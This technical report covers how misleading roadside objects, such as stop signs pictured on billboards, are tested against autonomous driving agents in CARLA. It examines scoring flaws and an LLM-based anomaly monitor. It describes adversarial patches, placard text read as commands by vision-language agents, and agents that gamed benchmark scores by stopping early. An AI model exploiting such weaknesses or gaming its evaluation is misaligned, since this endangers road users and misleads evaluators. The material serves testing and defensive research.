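# Testing Autonomous Vehicles Against Misleading Roadside Objects in CARLA and Other Driving Simulators

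## Misleading roadside objects and why they are tested in simulation

A misleading object is one on or beside the road that can make an autonomous vehicle take an action the situation does not require, or fail to take one it does. The usual example is a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement. Researchers study such objects mostly in driving simulators. They place the object along a fixed route through a simulated town, have the driving software drive a simulated car past it, and record whether the car stops, swerves or crashes. Two incidents that Tesla owners reported in 2021 prompted much of this work. Both involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises.

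### The two Tesla cases

On 14 April 2021, Andy Weedman wrote on Twitter that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard in an area without a stop sign, and that he had noticed the billboard there only after a few drives. The billboard, which included a picture of a stop sign, reminded drivers to stop for school buses, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Weedman followed up with a video in which the car goes from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. A phantom stop is a stop or hard braking for something that does not require it.

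The other case is from early June 2021. A Model 3 driver travelling at about 80 miles per hour filmed the dashboard screen, which shows the lanes, vehicles and signals the software has detected, and posted the clip on Reddit. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* described a constant stream of traffic lights on the screen, flying out of the truck ahead and over the Tesla. A second clip from the same driver showed that the truck was carrying traffic lights. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reported that they were switched off.

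The evidence in both cases consists of the drivers' own videos and press articles about them. The AI Incident Database's record of the truck case, *Incident 533*, is based on one tweet and one Futurism article. None of the articles uses the cars' logs. The billboard case has stronger evidence because Weedman's car braked at the same place on several drives and the video shows it stopping, though no video can show what the car would have done if the billboard had been blank. The truck video shows only a strange display, and Futurism wrote that the car never seemed to try to stop.

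Research papers have since claimed more about the truck than the press reports support. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, mention Autopilot "disengagements" behind the truck. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe premature stops in what appears to be the same case.

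Both incidents also involved older software. Tesla's stop-sign feature was still in beta, and owners had to switch it on themselves, as Levin noted in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*. The feature did not fail every time. Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020) describes a drive behind a vehicle with a stop sign fixed to its rear, during which Autopilot distinguished the moving sign from a real one. In 2024 Tesla replaced the hand-written driving rules in its Full Self-Driving software with a neural network. The two cases show that such failures have occurred on public roads, but they are weak evidence of how Tesla's cars behave now.

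### Types of driving agent

How a misleading object can affect a car depends on the driving agent, which is the complete software, including any hand-written rules, that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. The simulated car that the agent drives in a test is called the ego vehicle.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light, send data to perception software, which finds objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts the movements of other road users over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In a modular agent, separate programs do these jobs, so an engineer can read what passes from one to the next and replace a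 weak part. But errors also pass down the chain, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that later stages can amplify a mistake in perception.

An end-to-end agent replaces most of the chain with one neural network, trained as a whole to turn camera images into a path or into steering and acceleration. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, from 2024, is one example. Some end-to-end networks still produce a list of detected objects, but many do not, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists lack of interpretability as a significant problem with end-to-end networks. If a car whose network produces no such list stops beside a billboard, the tester cannot simply look up whether the network responded to the picture as if it were a real sign.

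More recent agents build on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text and, in some agents, driving actions. Hu and colleagues write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the inputs (camera images, the car's own speed and steering, and a text command such as "turn left at the next intersection"), *F* is the vision-language model, and *H* converts the model's internal result into an action *a*. The action may be a series of points for the car to drive through, or values for steering, throttle and brake. In single-system designs the model produces the action itself, while in dual-system designs it supplies slower guidance, such as a written decision, and a conventional planner works out the path.

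Vision-language models are trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures, so they might be expected to distinguish an advertisement from an instruction to drivers. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. In the study, eight models were shown the early part of short artificial driving videos with odd scenes and asked what a correct driver should do. The best model's answer exactly matched the expected action in 31 of 72 clips. None of the models was driving, so this result measures judgment about a scene and doesn't show how an agent built on one of them would behave.

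Simulators allow one more type of agent, a planner with privileged information. It reads exact facts, such as object positions, from the simulator, while a real car would have to perceive them. A planner that used only privileged information would never stop for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, since the simulator does not list the picture as a stop sign. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore combined privileged information with YOLOv8, a learned object detector. Their planner followed hand-written rules and read the map's own stop signs from the simulator once these came into the camera's view. It relied on YOLOv8 for any additional signs or lights, and the car stopped briefly at the nearest point of its path for each stop sign that YOLOv8 detected. Detecting the one on the billboard therefore always caused a phantom stop. Results from such an agent are informative about the detector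 and the stopping rule, but much less so about a single network that learned the whole driving task.

### Three kinds of misleading object

The largest group consists of ordinary images and objects in unusual places, which nobody needs to have tampered with. Loukas and colleagues collected twelve real scenes that had caused trouble for autonomous vehicles or could do so, including stop-sign graphics on the back of a truck, an advertisement with life-like cyclists across a car's rear window, and a printed picture of a road on a panel that blocked the actual road. The underlying problem is called a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of familiar things that changes their meaning. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) similarly defines it as individually recognizable objects in contextually unusual configurations. Many warning systems look for input that differs from the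 model's training data, so they may miss these scenes, because a stop sign and a billboard are each familiar and only their combination is rare.

An adversarial patch is a printed image optimized to make a vision model err. A program alters the image in small steps and keeps the changes that push the model's output closer to the desired mistake. The result may look like noise or decoration to a person. In an early demonstration against a production car, the security group Keen Security Lab used an optimization algorithm to generate such images against the lane recognition and automatic wipers of Tesla's Autopilot. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* reports that the researchers could get the car to drive into oncoming traffic by putting stickers on the road. The demonstration was on software version 18.6.1, which is long out of date.

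Written instructions are the newest kind of misleading roadside object, and they threaten only agents that can read. An agent built on a vision-language model receives its legitimate command as text, but its camera also picks up words on signs, shop fronts and placards. The agent may treat a sentence on a placard as part of its command.

An attacker can use an ordinary image, so intent does not determine which of these groups an object belongs to. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) made a Tesla stop by inserting a road sign into a digital billboard's advertisement for a split second.

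### The two errors, and their costs

A misleading object can make a car act unnecessarily or fail to act when it should. Adejumo and colleagues built a catalogue of 112 odd scenes, 42 of them derived from documented incidents, and specified a right and a wrong response for each. In one, a digital billboard at night shows a life-size car with glowing brake lights, and the wrong response is to brake at speed. In another, a fire hose full of water lies across the lane at the scene of a fire, and the wrong response is to mistake it for debris and drive over it. Recognizing that a scene is odd is therefore not enough to choose the right response, since an agent that braked for everything unusual would handle the fire hose correctly but not the billboard.

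Opinions differ on which error is worse. Levin thought it arguably safer for a Tesla to recognize too many stop signs than too few. Official findings on mild phantom braking give him some support. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined complaints about sudden slowing in 695,000 Tesla cars. Its closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. The cars did not come to a complete stop, and the investigators identified no collisions. NHTSA closed the case for those reasons but said it had not ruled out a defect. The report does not mention signs or billboards, and Weedman's full stop was harsher than the events it describes.

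A stationary car is in far more danger on a fast road than on a slow one. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that stood still on a freeway in Mesa with driver assistance engaged until another vehicle hit it from behind. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. These crashes are evidence that stopping on a freeway can be fatal, whatever causes the stop.

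Reducing one error can also increase the other. Jalopnik wrote of Weedman's billboard that engineers could probably train a car to ignore stop signs on billboards, but the car might then ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one. An agent that ignores all signs would score well on a test that contains only fake ones.

### How a correct detection leads to a wrong action

The billboard does show a stop sign, so a detector built to find stop signs in images should report it, and Jalopnik called the recognition impressive. In a modular agent, the problem arises when the detector passes its result to the planner. It sends a label, a position and a confidence score, but not the surrounding advertisement, which a human driver would use to recognize that the sign doesn't apply to traffic. The planner receives only "stop sign ahead" and applies the rule for stop signs, so the agent makes a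 mistake even though each part works as designed.

Elhafsi and colleagues therefore argue that no single component is to blame. They note that common collections of labelled driving images, such as BDD100K, do not separate working traffic lights from lights that a driver should disregard, so a detector trained on them does not learn the difference. This is their answer to the possible objection that the detector failed because it should report only signs that apply to the car. Adejumo and colleagues place such cases within the scope of ISO 21448, an international standard on unsafe behavior that arises without a fault in any component.

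In 2020, a Tesla mistook a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign and began to slow on a 40-mile-per-hour road before continuing, as Levin recounts. A more accurate detector would fix that kind of misdetection, but it might make the problem of signs pictured on billboards worse, because it would detect them from further away and with greater confidence.

### Closed-loop tests, open-loop tests and the case for simulation

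A car may fail even when none of its parts is faulty, so a tester has to watch what the car does, in either an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test plays a recording to the agent and compares its outputs with what happened in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it sees next.

In an open-loop test, an agent might be shown a recorded drive past a billboard at 35 miles per hour and wrongly command the car to brake. The next image still shows the car moving at 35, because the agent's commands do not affect the recording. The tester can count the wrong output but cannot tell whether it would have led to a brief error or a dangerous stop. In a closed-loop test, braking slows the car, so the billboard stays in view longer. This may prompt more braking until the car stops, or the agent may release the brake after a moment, as the Tesla did at the Burger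 King sign.

A closed-loop test on a real road puts people at risk and ties up a car, a safety driver and a closed stretch of road for each attempt. Waiting for misleading scenes to turn up in ordinary traffic is impractical because they are rare, which is the reason Adejumo and colleagues gave for generating videos artificially. A simulator avoids these problems and can also repeat a drive with the same weather and traffic, changing only one thing. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a collection of simulated videos for detecting unusual events in traffic, includes for each type of event a matching clip of the same scene without it. Weedman's video has no matching clip with a blank billboard. The main drawback of simulation is that a simulated road is only a model of a real one.

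CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, is the main platform for this work. It simulates vehicle movement and renders the ego vehicle's camera images, while the driving agent runs as a separate program that receives those images and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. Its public maps include city streets, suburbs, country roads and highways, and researchers can add their own objects. Elhafsi and colleagues placed a billboard with a stop sign and a truck carrying a traffic light along their routes. A CARLA test is closed-loop only if the agent's commands affect the simulation. *SENSE-VAD* also draws on 28 recorded CARLA drives, totaling 10,767 images, which an agent cannot change.

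## How a CARLA route test is built and scored

### The server, the map and the sensors

A CARLA test needs at least two programs, a server and a client. The server runs the simulation, and a researcher uses the client to request information from the server or change the simulation. The client connects to the server through a network address and a port, and several clients can connect at once. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) describes the client's main tool, an object called the *world*. Its functions add vehicles and pedestrians, change the weather and return the current state of the scene.

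CARLA has no ready-made agent of the kind researchers want to test, so many researchers take one from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which teams submit agents to drive set routes. The competition's software loads a town, puts the ego vehicle at the start of the route, mounts its sensors and keeps the simulated time. The towns differ greatly in size. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used Town 2, an urban map small enough for them to number every straight, curve and intersection. Town 13, by contrast, covers 100 square kilometers.

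The CARLA Leaderboard's current rules, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, allow an agent up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars. It may also have a satellite positioning receiver, a unit that measures acceleration and rotation, and a speedometer. Teams in the competition's MAP track also get a detailed road map. The organizers reject any agent that uses privileged information and ban the team that submitted it.

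The choice of track could affect a test with a misleading object. An agent with the road map could in principle check a stop sign in the camera image against the signs on the map, while an agent with only sensors has to judge from the image.

### The route, its scenarios and the traffic

The agent receives its route as a list of waypoints, which are positions on the map, each paired with one of six commands, such as "turn left at the intersection" or "continue in the current lane". Consecutive waypoints can be hundreds of meters apart, so an agent cannot drive by steering straight from one to the next. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), the test software turns the list into a line of points about one meter apart and gives the agent one target from that line at every step. On a road past a billboard, the command is to stay in the lane, and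 the agent has to decide from its sensors whether to stop.

A route also contains scenarios, which are scripted events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each scenario begins when the ego vehicle comes near its trigger point on the road, so slow and fast agents both encounter the event. A billboard needs no trigger because it can stand beside the road from the start, but a truck carrying traffic lights may need one so that it is in front of the ego vehicle at the right moment.

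The Leaderboard's software places other cars and pedestrians at random locations. A researcher who uses it unchanged can set how many there are, but not where they start or go. This can interfere with a test of a misleading object, since a random van may hide the object or give the ego vehicle a good reason to brake. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues wrote a framework called PCLA (Pretrained CARLA Leaderboard Agents) to remove this restriction. It takes the name of an agent, a route, a vehicle and a client connection, and runs the agent in any CARLA world the researcher has built.

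### Adding a misleading object

A custom object needs a shape, a position and a surface image, called a texture. One of two common ways to supply the texture is to edit it in the Unreal Engine 4 editor, the design program for the game engine CARLA runs on. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used the editor to put their own picture on the T-shirts of CARLA's standard pedestrians, then added those pedestrians to the scene like any others.

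The other way is to send the image from the client during the simulation, through an interface for replacing textures. Wong and colleagues did this with adversarial patches, which let them change the picture without changing the agent. CARLA's daylight bleached the patch's colors, so they switched the surface to a material that is unaffected by the scene's light and emits the picture's own colors. This made the colors easier to predict but removed the realistic lighting.

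Before relying on a new object, a tester should check that the agent can respond to it at all. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues first put their test picture on a stop-sign pole in place of the sign's face, and the car stopped much as it did for the real sign.

### The agent's loop of observation and command

Once the drive begins, the same cycle repeats until the route ends. The server supplies the latest sensor data, and the agent computes a command. The client applies the command to the ego vehicle, the server advances the world by one step, and the cameras record the new view. CARLA runs at 20 steps per second in the tests that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, so a car at 10 meters per second moves half a meter between images.

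If the agent's network predicts points to drive through, a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands, using a conventional formula that corrects the car's course and speed based on how far off they are. Some agents also have rules that override the network. NEAT and TCP, two agents that Wong and colleagues tested, steer toward the next GPS target if the network's predicted path points too far away from it. A tester who records only the final command cannot tell whether the network, the controller or an override rule produced it.

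### The infraction log and the driving score

At the end of each route, the software logs the route's length and duration, why the run ended, and a list of infractions with their map coordinates. The infraction categories include collisions, running red lights, running stop signs, leaving the route and driving too slowly, but there is no category for stopping without a reason.

The driving score for route *i* is

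*DS*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ is the percentage of the route that the agent completed and *P*ᵢ is the infraction penalty, a factor between 0 and 1. In version 2.1 of the Leaderboard,

*P*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ)

where *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c*ⱼ is the coefficient for that type. A clean drive has *P* = 1. The overall driving score is the average of the scores for all routes. Distance driven off the road does not count toward the score.

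Versions 1.0 and 2.0 multiplied together a fixed factor for each infraction, so *P*ᵢ = Πⱼ *p*ⱼ^*n*ⱼ. The table lists the values from CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, and from the current rules. The last column converts the new coefficients into the factor for a single infraction.

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor for one infraction in 2.1 |
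|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.588 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | none | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Scenario timeout | none | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Driving too slowly (largest penalty) | none | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
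| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.800 |

Suppose an agent completes a whole route but runs one stop sign and hits one other vehicle. Under version 2.1, the penalty is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.70) = 0.513, so the driving score is 51.3. Under version 2.0, the driving score is 100 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 48. The scores are close because the two versions treat single infractions almost alike, but they diverge as infractions accumulate.

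The CARLA Leaderboard's organizers introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 because teams had found they could raise their scores by stopping early. Under the old formula, an agent that hits one vehicle in every tenth of a route would score 6 after the first tenth and 7.2 after the second, but only 0.6 if it finished, so it would do best to stop after two tenths. The new formula gives the same agent 8.3 after two tenths and 12.5 at the end, so it scores higher by finishing. The organizers left the routes and scenarios unchanged but advise against comparing scores between the two versions.

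The sample log in the documentation does not follow the published formula. In the log, an agent that covered 25.4 percent of a route and ran one red light received a penalty factor of 0.8 and a score of 20.32. With the current red-light coefficient, the factor would be 0.714 and the score 18.1. Researchers who report driving scores should therefore state the version and calculate the scores for a few routes by hand.

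### What a phantom stop costs

Suppose the ego vehicle, on an eight-kilometer route, stops for ten seconds in front of a billboard that shows a stop sign. It then finishes the route without an infraction, and its route completion is 100 percent. The simulator's records don't list the picture as a stop sign, so the software neither requires a stop there nor penalizes one.

This ten-second stop is also unlikely to trigger any of the time limits. The software ends a route if the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. The four-minute scenario timeout applies to events that could block the ego vehicle indefinitely, such as an obstruction in its lane. The route as a whole also has a time limit, but an extra ten seconds will rarely push the agent over it.

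The minimum-speed penalty is the only rule that might apply. The software compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic each time the car completes a quarter of the route. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a check of the car's speed when it reaches the checkpoint. If so, a stop anywhere else carries no penalty. If the software instead averaged the speed over the whole quarter, the effect would still be slight. Traffic moving at 10 meters per second covers two kilometers in 200 seconds, so a ten-second halt over that distance would lower the average by about 5 percent. Even the largest possible penalty would leave a score of 71.4, and the log would record only slow driving, not the billboard. The score would most likely be 100 or close to it, the same as for a car that ignored the billboard.

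A car that stops permanently loses points. If it stops at 40 percent of the route, the software ends the run and the score is 40. In tests by Wong and colleagues on Leaderboard 1.0, patches on the road permanently stopped three different agents, and the software recorded an incomplete route each time.

A temporary stop can also lose points if a following car runs into the ego vehicle. The rules penalize collisions with vehicles and state no exception for those another driver causes, so one such crash would reduce a perfect score to 58.8. This depends on how the background traffic drives. If the simulated cars behind always brake in time, a stop that would be dangerous on a real freeway does not affect the score.

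### Measures that would detect it

The simplest addition is to record the ego vehicle's speed, position and brake command at every step. Wong and colleagues modified the Leaderboard's software to save such values. A tester could then count a phantom stop whenever the car stops near the misleading object and no vehicle, pedestrian, red light or real stop sign requires it to. The tester can easily check whether a stop was required by using the simulator's privileged information, which the agent itself may not use.

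A test that counts only full stops misses slowdowns like those NHTSA investigated in Tesla cars. Peak braking alone is also a poor measure, because losing 20 miles per hour over three seconds is a deceleration of only about 3 meters per second squared, which many drivers would consider firm but normal. It is therefore worth also recording the speed lost near the object, the time lost on the route and, if there is traffic behind, the smallest gap to the following car.

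None of these values proves that the object caused the stop. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues counted a stop only if it was complete and the agent was reporting a stop sign at the time. They could check the second condition because their agent, SimLingo, is built on a language model and describes what it sees in text. Even so, in one setup with two pedestrians walking beside the car in plain T-shirts, one run in ten met both conditions. A test therefore also needs enough drives without the misleading object to show how often the agent stops anyway.

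### Bench2Drive's short routes

The official routes for version 2 of the Leaderboard are 7 to 10 kilometers long and contain many scenarios. According to Jia and colleagues, every participating agent had a driving score below 10 out of 100 on them in 2024. Scores that low make it hard to tell which agent is better, or at what.

Jia and colleagues built Bench2Drive to compare driving systems in more detail. It has 220 routes, each about 150 meters long and containing a single scenario. There are 44 types of scenario, such as a car cutting in or a door opening into the lane, and each type appears on five routes in different towns and weather. The benchmark also includes a shared training set of 2 million images from an expert planner that used privileged information, so teams can compare methods trained on the same data.

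Short routes make a failure easier to attribute for two reasons. First, an infraction affects only the short route where it occurs, while on a long route the multiplied penalties can turn a small difference in behavior into a large difference in score. Jia and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90 percent of a long route three times, running no red lights, then one, then two, and scores 90, 63 and 44.1. Second, little else happens in 150 meters. If a car crashes in the sixth kilometer of a long route, an earlier mistake may have put it in the wrong lane, while on a short route the scenario itself is the more likely cause. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) kept the routes in *Fail2Drive* short for the same reason, averaging 219 meters.

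A short route, however, leaves little time to observe what the car does after it reacts to a billboard. A car at 10 meters per second covers 150 meters in 15 seconds, so a tester has to place the billboard early enough for the car to stop, restart and rejoin the traffic before the route ends.

Bench2Drive's four main measures include a driving score and a success rate. The driving score multiplies penalties as in Leaderboard 2.0, but leaves out the low-speed penalty. The success rate is the share of routes that the agent finishes in time and without any infraction. It is stricter than the driving score, since running one stop sign makes the whole route a failure. However, a phantom stop is not an infraction, so a route still counts as a success if the car stops for a billboard but arrives in time.

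The efficiency measure comes closer to detecting the stop. At 20 checkpoints, one for every 5 percent of the route, the software calculates the ego vehicle's speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby vehicles, then averages the results. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) confirms that Bench2Drive reports efficiency separately and leaves it out of the driving score.

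On a 150-meter route, the checkpoints are 7.5 meters apart. A car that brakes from 10 meters per second to a halt and speeds up again might pass five of them at reduced speed, which would lower its efficiency from 100 to about 92 percent. The length of the halt doesn't affect the score, because a stationary car reaches no checkpoints. If nearby cars also slow down, the car's efficiency falls less, because its speed is compared with theirs.

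### Why the comfort measure rewards a phantom stop

The comfort measure seems best suited to detecting sudden braking. The software divides a drive into one-second segments of 20 steps each and checks six quantities in each segment, including acceleration, turning rate, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The limits are based on recordings of human drivers, and the limit for braking is a deceleration of 4.05 meters per second squared. The score is the share of segments in which every quantity stays within its limits.

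A stationary car meets all these limits. Jia and colleagues deliberately count a blocked car as smooth because they consider its speed safe for people. A phantom stop can therefore raise the score. For example, a 15-second drive scores 40 percent if 6 of its 15 segments are comfortable. Adding a phantom stop with two seconds of harsh braking and ten seconds at a standstill makes 16 of 27 segments comfortable and raises the score to 59 percent.

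Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found this in real agents. Across eight driving models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent stationary. They also found mistakes in the calculation. For example, the code assumes 10 steps per second although CARLA records 20, which doubles the measured jerk. Correcting these mistakes was not enough, because one-second segments spent stationary still raised the score. Their replacement scores comfort per meter driven, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. With this version, a harsh phantom stop would lower the score and the time spent stationary would add nothing, but a gentle phantom stop would still go undetected.

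They also found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards the model's steering and aims the car at the next target point on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all steps. If a misleading object prompted the model to swerve, the controller could keep the car on course, and the test would record no effect.

To measure the controller's influence, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this behavior for two well-known models on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a car with no perception, which drove toward the target points at a constant 5 meters per second and scored 48.57. Ten routes is a small sample, but the result complicates tests with misleading objects, because a car that cannot detect a billboard, let alone be misled by one, scored nearly as high as both models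 did with the behavior enabled.

### Current top results

In June 2026, AlignDrive ranked first on CARLA Leaderboard's *Bench2Drive* page with a driving score of 89.07, followed by BridgeDrive with 86.87 and HiP-AD with 86.77. The best agent that Jia and colleagues tested in 2024 scored 64.22. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a runtime system to existing driving models. With the model AutoMoT, the system scored 97.71 on version 0.0.3 of the benchmark and 97.66 on version 0.0.4. It also raised the scores of two older models, SimLingo and TransFuser++, above 94.

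These scores are close to the top of the scale. Gerstenecker and colleagues list 97.0 for a rule-based planner that reads privileged information about exactly where everything is, and ROSE-Drive has about matched it. The scores show that agents now handle Bench2Drive's 44 kinds of traffic event well, but they don't measure how agents respond to misleading objects, because none of the 44 includes one.

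### How scoring may shape agents

Developers choose their designs partly by the score, so they may leave an error uncorrected if its penalty is light. The clearest case is the early stopping that led to version 2.1, which the Leaderboard's organizers observed and changed the formula to address. Jia and colleagues raise a related concern, that heavy penalties encourage overcautious driving. Never penalizing an unnecessary stop adds to that incentive.

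Stop signs may show the opposite problem. For *Dynamic Deception*, published in February 2026, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues needed an agent that halts fully at a stop sign and keeps driving where there is none. They found that only SimLingo did this among the 27 agents in PCLA, up from nine at its launch. They suggest that the other agents may fail because the penalty is mild, since running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8 and every other infraction lowers it more.

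The incentive to obey stop signs is weak. Only one of Bench2Drive's 44 scenario types is named for a stop sign, and it accounts for five of the 220 routes. An agent that ran the sign on all five but otherwise drove perfectly would lose less than half a point from its overall driving score and 2.3 percentage points from its success rate. Other routes may also pass stop signs, which would make these losses somewhat larger.

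But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. As Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note, end-to-end models usually learn by copying an expert driver's recorded paths, and the driving score is not used in that training. The score could still influence developers when they choose which training data to collect, which version of a model to submit and which faults to fix first. Another possible cause is the training data. Jia and colleagues point out that even a clip recorded for a particular interaction has only a few images of it. There may be similarly few images of a car waiting at a sign.

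Whatever the cause, the finding limits which agents are useful in a test with a pictured stop sign. An agent that drives past real stop signs will probably drive past a picture of one too, so a tester who has not checked how it responds to a real sign could mistake it for a robust agent.

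## The stop sign on a billboard as a test case

Studying phantom stops requires an agent that reliably obeys real stop signs, and few published CARLA agents do. In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues therefore wrote their own agent, which stops for every stop sign it detects. They built CARLA scenes modeled on the two Tesla cases and used them to test a runtime monitor, a separate program that analyzes the scene while the car drives and warns of likely failure.

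### The 69 cases

The researchers made each case by hand and spread the cases evenly over CARLA's public maps, which include suburbs, city streets, country roads and highways. Twenty are ordinary, or "nominal", cases, ten with real stop signs and ten with real traffic lights. In 16 others, a billboard or poster along the route shows a stop sign. In 18, a truck carries a traffic light that doesn't control anything. In the last 15, an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train is in the next lane.

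The strange objects pose a different problem from the billboards, because an elephant on a road is unusual in itself. Elhafsi and colleagues describe these models as rather cartoonish, so the elephant is probably also easier to pick out in CARLA than on a real road. A warning system could do well on the strange objects and still miss the billboards, so it helps to read each group's results separately.

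Sixteen billboards is a small sample. A monitor that catches 15 of them has a hit rate of 0.94, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.72 to 0.99.

### A planner that stops for every sign

The agent is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules. It has one forward-facing camera. It receives privileged information about the map's own signs and lights, and uses YOLOv8 to detect any others.

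For traffic lights, the planner must also determine the color. It counts the green, yellow and red pixels in the part of the image that contains the light and chooses the most common color. This method is crude for a light that is switched off, because a few reddish pixels could be enough for the planner to treat it as red.

Elhafsi and colleagues report that all the edge cases made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. They presumably mean the billboards and trucks, since the planner has no rule for responding to elephants. But the result is weak evidence of how easily driving agents are fooled, because the planner also has no rule for ignoring an extra stop sign or choosing a safer place to stop.

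This is a reasonable way to test a monitor, because a warning system needs failures to warn about, but "all" is not a failure rate for autonomous cars. To estimate that rate, a tester has to use agents that could ignore the object as they drive past it, as Gerstenecker and colleagues later did with printed images in *Fail2Drive*.

### How the monitor reaches its verdict

The monitor takes an image from the car's camera twice a second, or once every five meters at 10 meters per second. It passes the image to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, which searches for objects that match phrases supplied by the user. Elhafsi and colleagues wrote the phrases by combining a long list of objects with descriptions of their surroundings, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The phrases that match form a short written list of what is in view.

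The monitor inserts this list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, a text-only OpenAI model that predates GPT-4. The prompt asks four questions about each object:

- whether it is common to see while driving
- whether it can influence the vehicle's behavior
- whether the vehicle can drive safely in its presence
- whether it can cause unpredictable or unsafe maneuvers

The model then classifies each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or as an anomaly.

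The language model never receives the image, so OWL-ViT has to distinguish a stop sign from a picture of one. It can do this because "image of a stop sign on a billboard" is on the list of phrases it can assign to objects. The list was written by people who knew which anomalies they were going to test. On an open road, the monitor could report an odd combination only if someone had already put a phrase for it on the list.

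The prompt also contains a hint, in a worked example with a cyclist, a car and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light. The billboard and truck cases involve a similar mistake. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the model's explanations often stayed close to the example. When they removed the example, the answers became more inventive but less relevant and less reliable.

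The monitor has no access to the driving agent's internal data, and its warnings do not affect the car. The experiment therefore tests only whether the monitor recognizes an anomaly and does not show whether a warning would have prevented a phantom stop.

### Hits and false alarms in counts

The table below converts the paper's reported rates into approximate counts. The last column comes from a second run, in which the researchers replaced OWL-ViT's output with correct descriptions of each scene.

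| Type of drive | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False alarms with correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stop signs | none present | 28 of 309 (0.09) | 9 (0.03) |
| Real traffic lights | none present | 227 of 494 (0.46) | 74 (0.15) |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 15 of 16 (0.94) | 35 of 248 (0.14) | 10 (0.04) |
| Traffic light on a truck | 16 of 19 (0.84) | 39 of 197 (0.20) | 12 (0.06) |
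| Strange objects | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 24 of 337 (0.07) | 0 (0.00) |

The truck row has 19 anomalies although the researchers built 18 cases, perhaps because one truck left the camera's view and came back. The printed table wrongly gives the false-alarm rate for all nominal drives as 0.37. Its two nominal rows add up to about 255 false alarms in 803 observations, or 0.32. It also lists the share of these observations that the monitor correctly passed as 0.68, which implies the same 0.32 rate.

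The traffic-light result is the monitor's main weakness. At two observations a second, 494 observations are about four minutes of driving, so 227 false alarms is nearly one per second. No driver or planner could use such a warning. The monitor did better on the billboard drives, but 35 false alarms in 248 observations is still one every three or four seconds while no billboard was in view.

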